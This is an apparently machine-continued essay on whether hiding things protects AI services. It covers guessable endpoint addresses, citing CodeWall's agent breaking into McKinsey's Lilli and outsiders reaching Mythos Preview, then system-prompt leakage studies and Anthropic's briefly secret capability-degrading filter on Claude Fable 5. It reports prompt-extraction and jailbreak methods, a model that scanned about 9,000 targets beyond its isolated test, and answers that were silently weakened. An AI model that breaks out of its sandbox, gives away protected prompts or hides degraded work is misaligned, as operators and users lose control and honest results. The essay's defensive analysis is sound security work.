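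The discovery did not break the curves, because the seeds had been public since 2000 and a signature's security depends on the user's private key, which is unrelated to the seeds. Anthropic advised users that they didn't need to change anything. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that a backdoor is now much less plausible. Valsorda found that the known rules would allow roughly twice as many seeds as NIST published, and he could not explain why the others were left out.

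The outcome would have been much worse if the seeds had been meant to stay secret. A password or web address made the same way would look like 160 random bits, but once someone guessed the method, it would be only as strong as 26 random bits.

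## Do undisclosed endpoints still protect AI services?

The address of an AI service often doesn't look random, because the people who run it want names they can recognise. A company that builds one model's address from the product name and version will probably do the same for the next. Suppose an outsider who knows this habit can narrow an unreleased model's address to 20 names, 10 version numbers and 30 dates. The address then has 6,000 possibilities, or between 12 and 13 bits of entropy. A person trying one every five seconds would need more than eight hours to try them all, while a program making ten requests a second would need ten minutes.

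A company can prevent guessing by making an endpoint's address long and random, as file-sharing services do with links that open a document for anyone who has them. But people don't guard addresses the way they guard passwords. Browsers keep addresses in their history, servers write them to logs, and colleagues paste them into emails. Programmers who build on a service also need a list of its endpoints, which outsiders may be able to find.

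### Scanning before agents

Attackers could easily find unlisted machines long before they had AI agents. IPv4, the older and still widely used internet addressing system, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows only about 4.3 billion of them. In 2013 Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan released ZMap, a free program that could probe nearly every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes from a single computer with a fast connection. Search engines such as Shodan, launched in 2009, scan the internet and let anyone look up the results, so an attacker may not have to scan at all.

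A scan of this kind shows only that a machine answers. One machine can host hundreds of services, and a visitor may need the right name to reach any of them. The newer numbering system, IPv6, also has too many addresses for anyone to try them all. But certificates can reveal these names. A website needs a certificate to encrypt its traffic, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has required new public certificates to appear in public logs. A new server's name therefore usually becomes public as soon as the server gets its certificate, unless the company uses a certificate that covers every name under its domain.

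Agents add little to finding machines. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model scanned "roughly 9,000 targets" during a security test that was supposed to stay in an isolated environment. ZMap could probe that many addresses in a fraction of a second, although the model may have examined each one more closely. Most of the effort used to come after the scan, when a person had to decide which machines looked interesting and what to try on them. Agents can now make those decisions and carry out the attempts.

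### McKinsey's list of endpoints

The consulting firm McKinsey launched an internal AI platform called Lilli in 2023. Its consultants use Lilli to chat with a model, analyse documents and search the firm's research. In February 2026 a security startup, CodeWall, directed an agent to attack Lilli.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an agent that started with a domain name and no password, inside knowledge or human help. The agent found Lilli's technical documentation on the open internet, including a list of more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database and was vulnerable to SQL injection, a very old type of flaw that lets an outsider slip database commands into a request. The agent learned from the database's error messages, and after fifteen attempts it was receiving live data. Within two hours, according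 to CodeWall, it could read and change the entire production database, including Lilli's system prompts.

CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the break-in cost 20 dollars in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Like the 50 dollars for the OpenBSD run, this figure covers only a successful attempt, and CodeWall does not say how many other companies its agent tried and failed to break into.

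The agent did not have to guess any addresses. If 22 of about 200 endpoints are open, someone picking from the list at random would need about nine tries on average to find an open one, and a program can try the whole list in about a minute. Hiding the documentation would have made this step harder, but perhaps not by much, since a web application often has to send the user's browser the endpoint addresses it needs.

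CodeWall says Lilli had been running for over two years without McKinsey's own scanners finding the problem, and that a popular free scanner also missed it. This is believable because the database flaw was an unusual variant. The missing login requirements were much easier to spot. Anyone at McKinsey with the list of endpoints could have sent each one a request without a login and noted which ones answered.

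According to CodeWall's timeline, the startup reported the flaw on 1 March, and the next day McKinsey closed all the open endpoints and took the documentation off the public internet. Closing the endpoints fixed the flaw. If McKinsey had only hidden the documentation, anyone who had already saved a copy could still have used the endpoints.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information.

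McKinsey's denial and CodeWall's account could both be true, because the denial concerns access to data, while CodeWall's figures mostly concern data its agent could have reached. CodeWall said 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts were exposed. A personal commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but the scale unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its figures might count database rows rather than records the agent opened. The commentary also criticizes CodeWall for blurring the difference between data the agent could have reached, data it accessed and data it took away.

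The two sides also disagree about whether the files were at risk. A person close to McKinsey said the file names were visible but the files themselves were stored separately and never at risk. CodeWall refers to direct download addresses "for anyone who knew where to look". If CodeWall is right, some files may have been protected only by an unlisted address.

CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the result sound dramatic. It sells automated attacks of this kind as a testing service, and its account ends with an invitation to potential customers. It is unclear whether CodeWall had permission. Price told The Stack that CodeWall considered McKinsey's policy on reporting flaws to be explicit authorisation, but according to the commentary, nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live systems. The count of 22 open endpoints comes from CodeWall and does not appear in McKinsey's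 statement.

Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that these were classic failures that "just happened to reach an AI system". That seems right, and a skilled person could have found the same way in. But a skilled person's time is expensive, so a company could reasonably hope that nobody would spend it on an internal tool. Price had asked a model to suggest well-known organisations that publish a policy on reporting flaws, and it picked McKinsey. Being an unlikely target offers little protection when choosing a target and attacking it both take so little effort.

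Sometimes a person who has the address doesn't need to exploit a flaw. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) compares Lilli with Sears Home Services, an American repair business that used AI chatbots and voice agents. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, found three of the company's databases online with no password. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. Some of the recordings continued for hours after the call ended, capturing sound from the household.

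### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and a source who asked not to be named.

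The group guessed where the model was using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that the group knew Anthropic's conventions for formatting web addresses.

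The secrecy of this address failed against a human search. The published accounts attribute the guess to people who knew Anthropic's habits, though Fortune (2026) calls the group "AI-fueled", so its members may have had some help from AI. The group gained access within a day, so an agent could hardly have done much better.

The guess alone was not enough. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the group also relied on the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised use through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

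The public accounts don't make clear what the contractor's access was supposed to cover. It may have allowed work with Anthropic's models generally, with no check on whether this person was entitled to use Mythos. In that case, only the unknown address kept the contractor from using it. A service needs to check what a user is allowed to access even after a login has established who they are. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* draws a similar lesson about restricting a model through contractors' systems instead of technical controls.

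Even without the Mercor leak, the address would probably not have stayed secret for long. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Kerckhoffs objected to codebooks for the same reason. All the users of a service may share its address, whereas each can have a different password that the company can cancel separately. If one user passes the address on, the company can't tell who did it and has to move the service for everybody.

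### If the full list were public

A defender can apply Kerckhoffs's principle to endpoints by asking whether the service would still be safe if someone published its full list of addresses. Many AI services already pass this test. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the addresses of their commercial models in their documentation, because a request does nothing useful without a secret key tied to a customer's account.

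Lilli failed this test, if CodeWall's account is right. A stranger who had the address of Mythos Preview would apparently still have needed a contractor's access, so that service might have passed the test for strangers but failed it for contractors. Defenders should therefore apply the test separately to strangers, contractors, and employees who have no need to use the service.

The defender can also run the test as an experiment, giving an agent the complete list of endpoints and no password to see what it can reach, then repeating the test with an ordinary contractor's login. Wharton recommends requiring authentication on every endpoint and using autonomous agents to test the result. If a break-in costs close to CodeWall's 20 dollars, a company can afford to repeat the experiment after every change to the service. Some endpoints, such as the login page, have to accept requests from people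 who haven't logged in, so the defender also has to check what each open endpoint can access. An open endpoint shouldn't be able to write to the main database without a very strong reason.

The experiment covers only what is on the list, and companies tend to forget old test servers and software that suppliers run for them. Anthropic had trouble with suppliers again in October 2026, when agents got into some of its business systems through other companies' software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents belonged to Cathedral, a security startup in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*). That is modest evidence that a service can withstand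 attacks by agents that know where it is, though it comes from the company under attack and covers only a few days.

Hiding an address still has some value. Programs that scan the internet for easy targets will send fewer requests to a service they can't find, which saves computing and keeps the logs shorter, so an intruder is easier to spot if somebody reads them. If a company blocks visitors after 50 wrong guesses, someone guessing blindly among the 6,000 possibilities in the earlier example has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding the service before being blocked. The chance is much higher for someone who can open new connections from elsewhere, or who knows the naming habits well enough to need only a few guesses, as the Mythos group apparently did.

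An unlisted address can also give engineers a little time to repair a flaw, so it is sensible to take documentation offline during an emergency. But it can't replace a login, because it doesn't identify visitors or limit what each of them may do, and a contractor who leaves the company will still know it.

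## Does it matter if a system prompt is secret?

An outsider has to find an endpoint before attacking it, but anyone who can talk to a chatbot is already interacting with a model that has the system prompt in its input. Many operators still treat the prompt as confidential, and a few include information that could do real damage if a customer saw it.

### What operators hide

A system prompt usually tells the model what role to play, how to behave and how to use its tools. It can be a few lines or many pages long. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Flavio describes reading all 29 versions Anthropic had published for its Claude apps. The earliest told the model little more than who it was, the date, when its knowledge ended and how detailed its answers should be. The latest run to thousands of words and include product details, safety rules, writing advice and recent news.

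Some operators hide the prompt because writing it was most of the work of making the product. If an app runs on another company's model, a competitor who copies the prompt can offer much the same app. Others hide it because they hope customers won't argue with a rule they can't see, such as a limit on discounts. Some developers also put a password or an API key (a code that lets one program use another at the key owner's expense) in the prompt, because the app needs it and the prompt is a convenient place for it.

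In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined prompts that had leaked from more than a thousand apps. Every prompt contained the app's task instructions and rules, in enough detail for someone to copy the app. About 4.7 per cent exposed material from private documents, and 2.9 per cent gave personal details of the developer, such as a home address. Only 1.6 per cent, or about 17 apps, exposed keys or other credentials. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the developer's key to a mapping service.

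### Why models give prompts away

An ordinary program can store a password where nothing a user types can reach it. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages and any documents it retrieves as a single stream of text. Labels mark the source of each part, but as Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) point out in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, these labels are only conventions. Nothing in the way the model is built keeps the parts separate. The operator also can't withhold the prompt from the model, because the model needs it to write its answers.

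AI companies therefore train models to give some instructions priority. OpenAI's models are supposed to rank system messages above instructions from an app's developer, and the developer's instructions above the user's requests. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes extra training that raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user instructions from 0.83 to 0.95. That is a large improvement, but a rule in a prompt is still much less reliable than a hard barrier such as a bank's login page.

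Yang and colleagues looked inside three small open models to see what happens when this training fails. As a model writes, it gives some earlier words more weight than others. When an attempt to extract a prompt succeeded, weight tended to shift from the instruction forbidding disclosure to the user's request, often starting with the first word of the answer. The initial difference was small, but a later step in the calculation greatly amplified it.

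This is only a correlation, but the team also built a defence that pulls the weight back towards the instruction. It worked about as well as the best existing defences and did less harm to the app's usefulness. The defence requires access to the model's internals, which a large platform may have but a shop that rents a model does not.

Prompts can also leak through flaws in the software that runs the model, which training the model can't prevent. OSV's vulnerability listing *PYSEC 2026 2741* (2026) describes a version of Open WebUI, a program for running chat models, that sent administrators' prompts to ordinary users.

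### How often prompts leak

The largest count comes from Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*), who used an automated tool to test 14,904 custom GPTs drawn at random from OpenAI's store. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions. About 92 per cent of those tested were vulnerable to prompt leakage, meaning they could be made to reveal these instructions.

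Yang and colleagues tested 200 apps on each of six commercial platforms, and 1,064 of the 1,200 leaked their system prompts. The rate ranged from 81 to 93.5 per cent across platforms. Because the true prompts were secret, the team checked with the developer where they could. Otherwise they counted a leak only if much the same text came back in at least seven of ten repeats and two researchers agreed. This rules out most random inventions, but a model could conceivably invent the same plausible prompt each time. The same doubt applies to *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that an AI agent recovered the prompts of all 41 commercial models it tried, with 20 attempts at each.

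Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem by writing the prompt themselves. They gave 363 models a random 16-character code with strict instructions never to reveal it, then had an AI agent, steered by a researcher, try to obtain it. Only an exact copy of the code counted. Seventeen models could not be tested. The agent got the code from 296 of the remaining 346, or about 86 per cent.

A random code of 16 letters and digits has about 95 bits of entropy, which makes it far too hard to guess, but this gave no protection here because the models had the code and revealed it. The search also required little human patience. At one stage the researcher left the agent to work alone for about five and a half hours, and it obtained the code from 59 more models.

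The newest models did much better, and Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 were among the 50 that did not reveal the code. Once only the most resistant models remained, about 2,700 further conversations produced just one more code. But GPT-5 did not reveal the code, while the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all revealed it, so an operator who upgrades to a newer model may make leaks more likely.

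Holding out is also weak evidence that a model will keep its prompt secret, because those 2,700 conversations come to only about 54 for each remaining model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the 50, failed on about 0.05 per cent of automated attempts to override its instructions, or one in 2,000. If each attempt were independent, a model with that failure rate would have about a 97 per cent chance of getting through 54 attempts without failing. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, an attacker would expect to pay about two dollars for a success. OpenAI's figure covers many kinds of override, so the rate for leaking a prompt may differ.

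Another limitation of the test is that the codes had no meaning. A model might guard something labelled as a password or a patient's record more carefully, but Serpa and colleagues did not test that.

Telling the model to keep the prompt secret seems to help only a little. About 52 per cent of the leaking apps that Yang and colleagues studied had such an instruction, but they don't say how many of the apps that didn't leak also had one, so we can't tell from this figure how well the instruction works. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect more directly in a controlled test. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6 per cent, and a longer one that described known attacks reduced it by 18 per cent.

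Stronger protection has so far made apps worse, by more than most shops would accept to hide a discount rule. Yang and colleagues compared seven existing defences, scoring both leakage and the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. On one of Meta's Llama models, defences that only reworded the prompt kept answer quality above 7, but their leakage scores were between 5.6 and 7.1. Two methods that replaced the readable prompt with learned numbers cut leakage almost to the minimum of 1, but answer quality fell to between 4.4 and 5.3.

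### Treating the prompt as public

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security advice, says in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that operators should not use it as a security control. On this view, disclosure does little harm in itself. The danger comes from putting a password in the prompt or relying on the prompt alone to enforce a limit.

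OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the app and watching how it responds. Even if the prompt is secret, a customer can discover a ten per cent discount limit by asking for twelve per cent, then eleven, then ten.

As of September 2026, Anthropic published current and past system prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, but not for its agent products Claude Code and Cowork (Willison, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). The archive goes back to July 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that the public version left out descriptions of the model's tools (*Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, 2025).

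xAI's current practice is harder to establish. The company began publishing prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025, and in November the Future of Life Institute found that its public repository covered Grok 4 on both xAI's website and the social network X. Yet five months later Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab that published prompts for its chat systems. Either xAI had let the repository fall out of date or Willison overlooked it.

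Publishing system prompts is useful because developers won't knowingly put a password in a public document. But a small developer whose whole product is a clever prompt has much more to lose by publishing it than Anthropic or xAI. Those companies sell access to models that cost vast sums to train, and a rival who copies their prompts still doesn't have the models.

### What secrecy is still worth

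That developer has good reason to keep the prompt private. Serpa and colleagues mention public collections of prompts taken from more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit. A competitor can read in an afternoon what may have taken a team months of trial and error. Hiding the prompt at least makes copying less convenient, and does little harm if the operator uses secrecy only to protect product work.

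Keeping a system prompt secret may also stop attackers from reading its rules. Zheng and colleagues argue that a leaked prompt reveals which exceptions the model will accept, so an attacker can design a request to fit one of them. Of the prompts that Yang and colleagues obtained, 0.8 per cent contained rules for defending the underlying model against misuse. Someone who can read those rules needs fewer attempts to find a gap in them.

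OWASP is not entirely consistent on this point. It warns that if a banking chatbot's prompt reveals that a customer's daily transfer limit is $5,000, attackers could use this knowledge to exceed the limit. But knowing the limit doesn't help anyone exceed it if the bank's own computers check every payment. If they don't, the bank already has a serious problem, and a customer could exceed the limit without ever seeing the prompt.

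Companies disagree about how serious a leak is. When Yang and colleagues reported their findings, Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four vendors acknowledged the reports without formally rating them. OSV's listing for Open WebUI also has a medium rating. These ratings are reasonable if a leak might expose a key or private documents, but they would be too high for a prompt with only a job description and some style advice.

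An operator can sensibly keep a prompt private, but it would be reckless to rely on its secrecy when leak rates were above 80 per cent on every platform tested.

### Reading a prompt and changing it

An attacker who can rewrite a prompt is much more dangerous than one who can only read it. CodeWall says that its agent broke into McKinsey's database and could have silently rewritten the 95 prompt configurations that controlled how Lilli advised the firm's consultants. Wharton treats this as a threat to the integrity of McKinsey's decisions and recommends access controls, version records, integrity checks and a way to undo unauthorised changes.

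Insiders can change system prompts too. On 14 May 2025, someone altered the instructions of the Grok bot on X without authorisation, bypassing xAI's normal review. xAI then began publishing its prompts. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that it also added checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review.

Publishing a system prompt can help people notice tampering, because outsiders can compare the chatbot's behaviour with its published instructions. This only works if the published prompt is the one in use. In July 2025, xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt for antisemitic output from Grok, but Willison found that the passage did not appear in the prompt's published history.

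### A customer-service prompt

Suppose a shop's chatbot can look up orders and issue refunds. Its system prompt contains an instruction to keep answers short and friendly, a rule against refunds above 50 dollars without a manager's approval, and the password to the order database.

The rule about tone can stay in the system prompt. A customer who reads it learns nothing useful, and one who persuades the model to ignore it gets a rude answer. The shop may want to fix that, but it doesn't need a security system for it.

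The shop can also let customers read the refund limit, but it can't rely on the model to enforce it. If the model fails as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did in testing, about two dollars' worth of automated attempts could get a refund of any size the payment system allows. The chatbot should only be able to send a request to a separate refund program. That program identifies the customer from their login, checks what they paid, and rejects anything above 50 dollars unless a manager has approved it. Repeated attempts to persuade the chatbot won't change the result of that check.

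The program also has to count earlier refunds, or a customer could collect 50 dollars several times. Someone still has to decide whether a 40-dollar refund is deserved. Serpa and colleagues advise against leaving consequential decisions to a language model alone, so the shop might require proof of a return or send doubtful cases to its staff.

The limit is worth keeping in the prompt as well, because a payment check can't stop a chatbot from saying something embarrassing. Including it makes the model less likely to promise a payment that the program will block. In 2023 a chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar and called this a "legally binding offer". The vendor withdrew the bot.

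The shop has to remove the password from the prompt. The model doesn't need it, because a program on the shop's server can hold the password, connect to the database and return only the orders of the customer who is logged in. The shop must also change the password, because someone may already have copied it.

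## Are filters stronger when their rules are hidden?

A chatbot can leak its system prompt because the model has to read it. A filter is separate from the model, which normally never sees the filter's rules and so can't be persuaded to repeat them. Providers can therefore keep a filter secret much more easily than a prompt, but how much this helps depends on what they hide.

A provider can hide that a filter exists. It can disclose the filter but hide its rules, such as which topics it blocks and how suspicious a request has to look to trigger it. Or it can hide whether the filter acted on a particular request, for example by giving a weaker answer without saying so.

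An attacker has to learn only once that a filter exists and what it covers, but must discover the outcome of each request separately, even after reading a full description of the filter. Unlike ordinary obscurity, hiding outcomes can therefore keep working after attackers know how the system works.

### Searching without a clear signal

The earlier search for a one-in-10,000 jailbreak cost only about 10 dollars because a program could recognise a success immediately. If every attempt instead returned a plausible answer, and the attacker needed a one-dollar experiment to tell a full-strength answer from a weakened one, the expected cost would rise to about 10,000 dollars, even though the filter would be no better at spotting dangerous requests.

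An attacker also loses guidance when a filter blocks attempts silently. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that an automated search can find jailbreaks when its only feedback is whether a filter flagged each attempt. The automated attacker that Anthropic built to test its own filters could rewind a conversation whenever a filter blocked it. If the filter had acted silently, the program would have had no cue to rewind.

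Hiding a filter's decisions helps much less if the attacker can check the answers another way. Someone who asks for a working exploit can test it on a spare machine. Advice on training a large AI model is harder to check, because a lab may need an expensive training run to find out whether the advice was good.

### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried a silent safeguard in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Anthropic's launch announcement described filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a filter caught a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time.

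The announcement left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, a report on its safety tests. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original. The safeguard applied to requests for help developing frontier AI models, including work on training systems and AI chips, and would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the model less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or fine-tuning a small part of it.

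Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to roughly 30 per cent of their requests. The real share was probably lower, since AI developers tend to send more traffic than average.

Anthropic had therefore disclosed, though not prominently, that the safeguard existed and roughly what it covered, and planned to hide only the outcomes. Researchers noticed the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access in an "under the table fashion" appalling. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee,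 complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease needed help with the AI part.

On Wednesday Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) dates the revision to 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own programs to the model get a refusal with a reason and category, unless they have set up another model to answer instead.

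The restriction remained. Anthropic defended it partly on national security grounds, saying that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Some critics still objected to the restriction. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the leading model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. That objection applies equally to a visible safeguard. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, however, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from developing frontier models with Fable 5, but made a serious mistake by acting silently.

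### The case for silence

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it originally chose an invisible safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. According to the company, an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a filter catches by mistake).

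This argument is better than critics generally acknowledged. If attackers can see every block, they can look for requests that fall just outside the filter's boundary. The provider then has to set the boundary well short of anything dangerous, which blocks many harmless requests. If blocks are hidden, a smaller margin might be enough, so fewer honest users would be affected. After the reversal, Anthropic did warn that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

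Some critics replied that silence wouldn't stop the people Anthropic was most worried about. They argued that a well-funded foreign lab would study the answers for a few hours, learn to recognise the weakened ones and treat them as refusals, and that only ordinary users, who lack the time and expertise to do this, would be fooled.

But a lab that has never seen Fable 5's full-strength answers may not know what is missing. A mediocre answer could mean that the safeguard acted, that the question was hard, or that the model is weak in that area.

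How much protection this gives depends on how well the lab can tell the difference. If mistakes are independent, a lab that judges correctly 60 per cent of the time needs about 65 judgements for a majority vote to be right 95 per cent of the time, while a lab that judges correctly 90 per cent of the time needs three. The extra work is equivalent to about six bits of entropy for the first lab and is small for the second.

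Anthropic replaced the safeguard so quickly that outsiders had little chance to measure their own accuracy. The system card hints that it is hard to weaken a model without users noticing. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that a user might well have noticed, although the released version seems to have been subtler.

The critics seem too confident in their estimate of a few hours. But a serious lab can test bad advice and discard it without knowing why it is bad. Silence would make the lab run more tests and might delay it considerably, but wouldn't stop it.

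Anthropic didn't use silence against cyberattacks, even though silence may make a filter harder to beat and a jailbreak there could do more immediate harm. One good reason not to use it is that attackers can often test an exploit with little effort, so silence may hide less from them. It could also endanger defenders. A company that asks a model to check its software, and gets a deliberately weak search that finds nothing, may conclude that the software is safe.

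### What silence costs honest users

A researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend a week looking for a mistake in their own work. Had the model visibly refused, they could have rephrased the request, used another model or complained. Anthropic meant the safeguard to be narrow, but there is no clear line between frontier development and much other AI research, including research on making models safer. Some safety researchers couldn't tell whether their work would trigger it and became reluctant to use Fable 5. This uncertainty can affect far more work than the 0.03 per cent of traffic for which Anthropic expected to weaken answers.

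Users also can't report false positives that they can't see, and a filter may need a lot of correction. At launch, Fable 5's biology filter caught most requests related to biology and chemistry, which Anthropic admitted was too broad. By August the company had cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

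Anthropic might have corrected some silent mistakes without complaints, because it keeps traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. But its staff would have had to judge from the records alone which users had harmless purposes, and the company would have been under less pressure to fix mistakes that users couldn't see. If the safeguard had gradually spread to other subjects, outsiders might have noticed the model getting worse without knowing why.

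The damage to trust is harder to measure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect told WIRED that Anthropic seemed to be saying it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Trust has practical value to a company that relies on outsiders to test its filters and report jailbreaks.

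Anthropic was right to reverse the policy. Secrecy could delay a few capable adversaries for an unknown time, but it left every honest AI researcher wondering whether the model was giving its best answers. The balance might be different when a provider already has strong evidence that an account is attacking it, because few honest users would then receive weakened answers.

### Publishing a filter for others to test

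Computer security specialists have argued for decades about how much to reveal. Hall and colleagues describe coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a compromise that many now accept. Someone who finds a flaw first reports it privately, the developer gets time to fix it, and the finder then publishes it so that users know about the risk and other designers can avoid the mistake. Many companies also pay for such reports. However, Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's warning that open source code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

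AI companies can borrow much of this. Anthropic's system card describes a two-stage cyber filter for Fable 5. A probe examines the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic also described the kinds of data it used to train the filter, and it let outside teams attack the filter before launch. Publishing this much helps outsiders judge the design and reveals little to an attacker about which particular request will get through.

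Publishing the filter itself would be riskier than publishing a cipher, because a filter has no separate key to keep secret. What it blocks depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights could test attempts on their own computer and get instant feedback, and the provider couldn't notice the failures or close an account. Testing against the probe would also require a copy of the model it reads, but a leak of both would remove most of the obstacles.

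A good software patch removes a flaw, usually without affecting honest users, but repairing a filter often means blocking more harmless requests. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the model's cyber safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality.

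Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the researchers' bypass technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the bypass had revealed little. Anthropic doesn't say in this account whether the researchers relied on seeing which requests were blocked, so the incident doesn't prove that visible filters are easy to probe.

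The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic attributed part of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal rates a jailbreak on how much it lets someone do, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily someone can obtain it. On the last criterion, a technique that takes specialist knowledge scores lower than one already available online, so obscurity reduces the score, but that reduction can disappear overnight if somebody posts the technique.

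Filters are easier to fix than the memory chips discussed earlier, because the provider runs the filters on its own servers and can replace them for all users at once. Keeping a flaw secret for a short time can therefore be useful.

### Which details are worth hiding

A provider gains almost nothing from hiding the existence of a filter that visibly blocks requests, because the first block reveals it. The broad topics it covers are nearly as hard to hide, since an attacker can discover them with a few ordinary requests. Honest users need to know these topics to decide whether a model suits their work, so the provider should publish them.

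A filter's exact boundary and training examples are worth keeping private. Their secrecy lasts until someone has tried enough requests to find a useful gap, and the provider can partly restore it by retraining the filter. Trajectory Labs, an outside team, took five days to adapt a jailbreak strategy that worked on an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. This is only one case, but it suggests that changing a filter may delay skilled attackers by only days. The filter's weights are worth protecting for as long as it is in use, and probably longer if its successor resembles it.

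A newly discovered bypass should stay private until the provider has fixed it and warned other companies whose filters may share the weakness, which may take days or weeks. After that, publishing a general description helps other designers, but the exact wording of a successful attack may be worth withholding for longer because it might still work on models that haven't been updated.

A provider can tell users that a filter blocked a request without revealing how close the request came to passing. Anthropic's category labels reveal slightly more than a plain notice, but they help developers find which part of a program caused the problem. An automated search can make progress with only a yes or no, so a provider that tells users about blocks also needs to notice when someone is collecting thousands of them.

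## Is a model safe if the phrasings that defeat it are rare?

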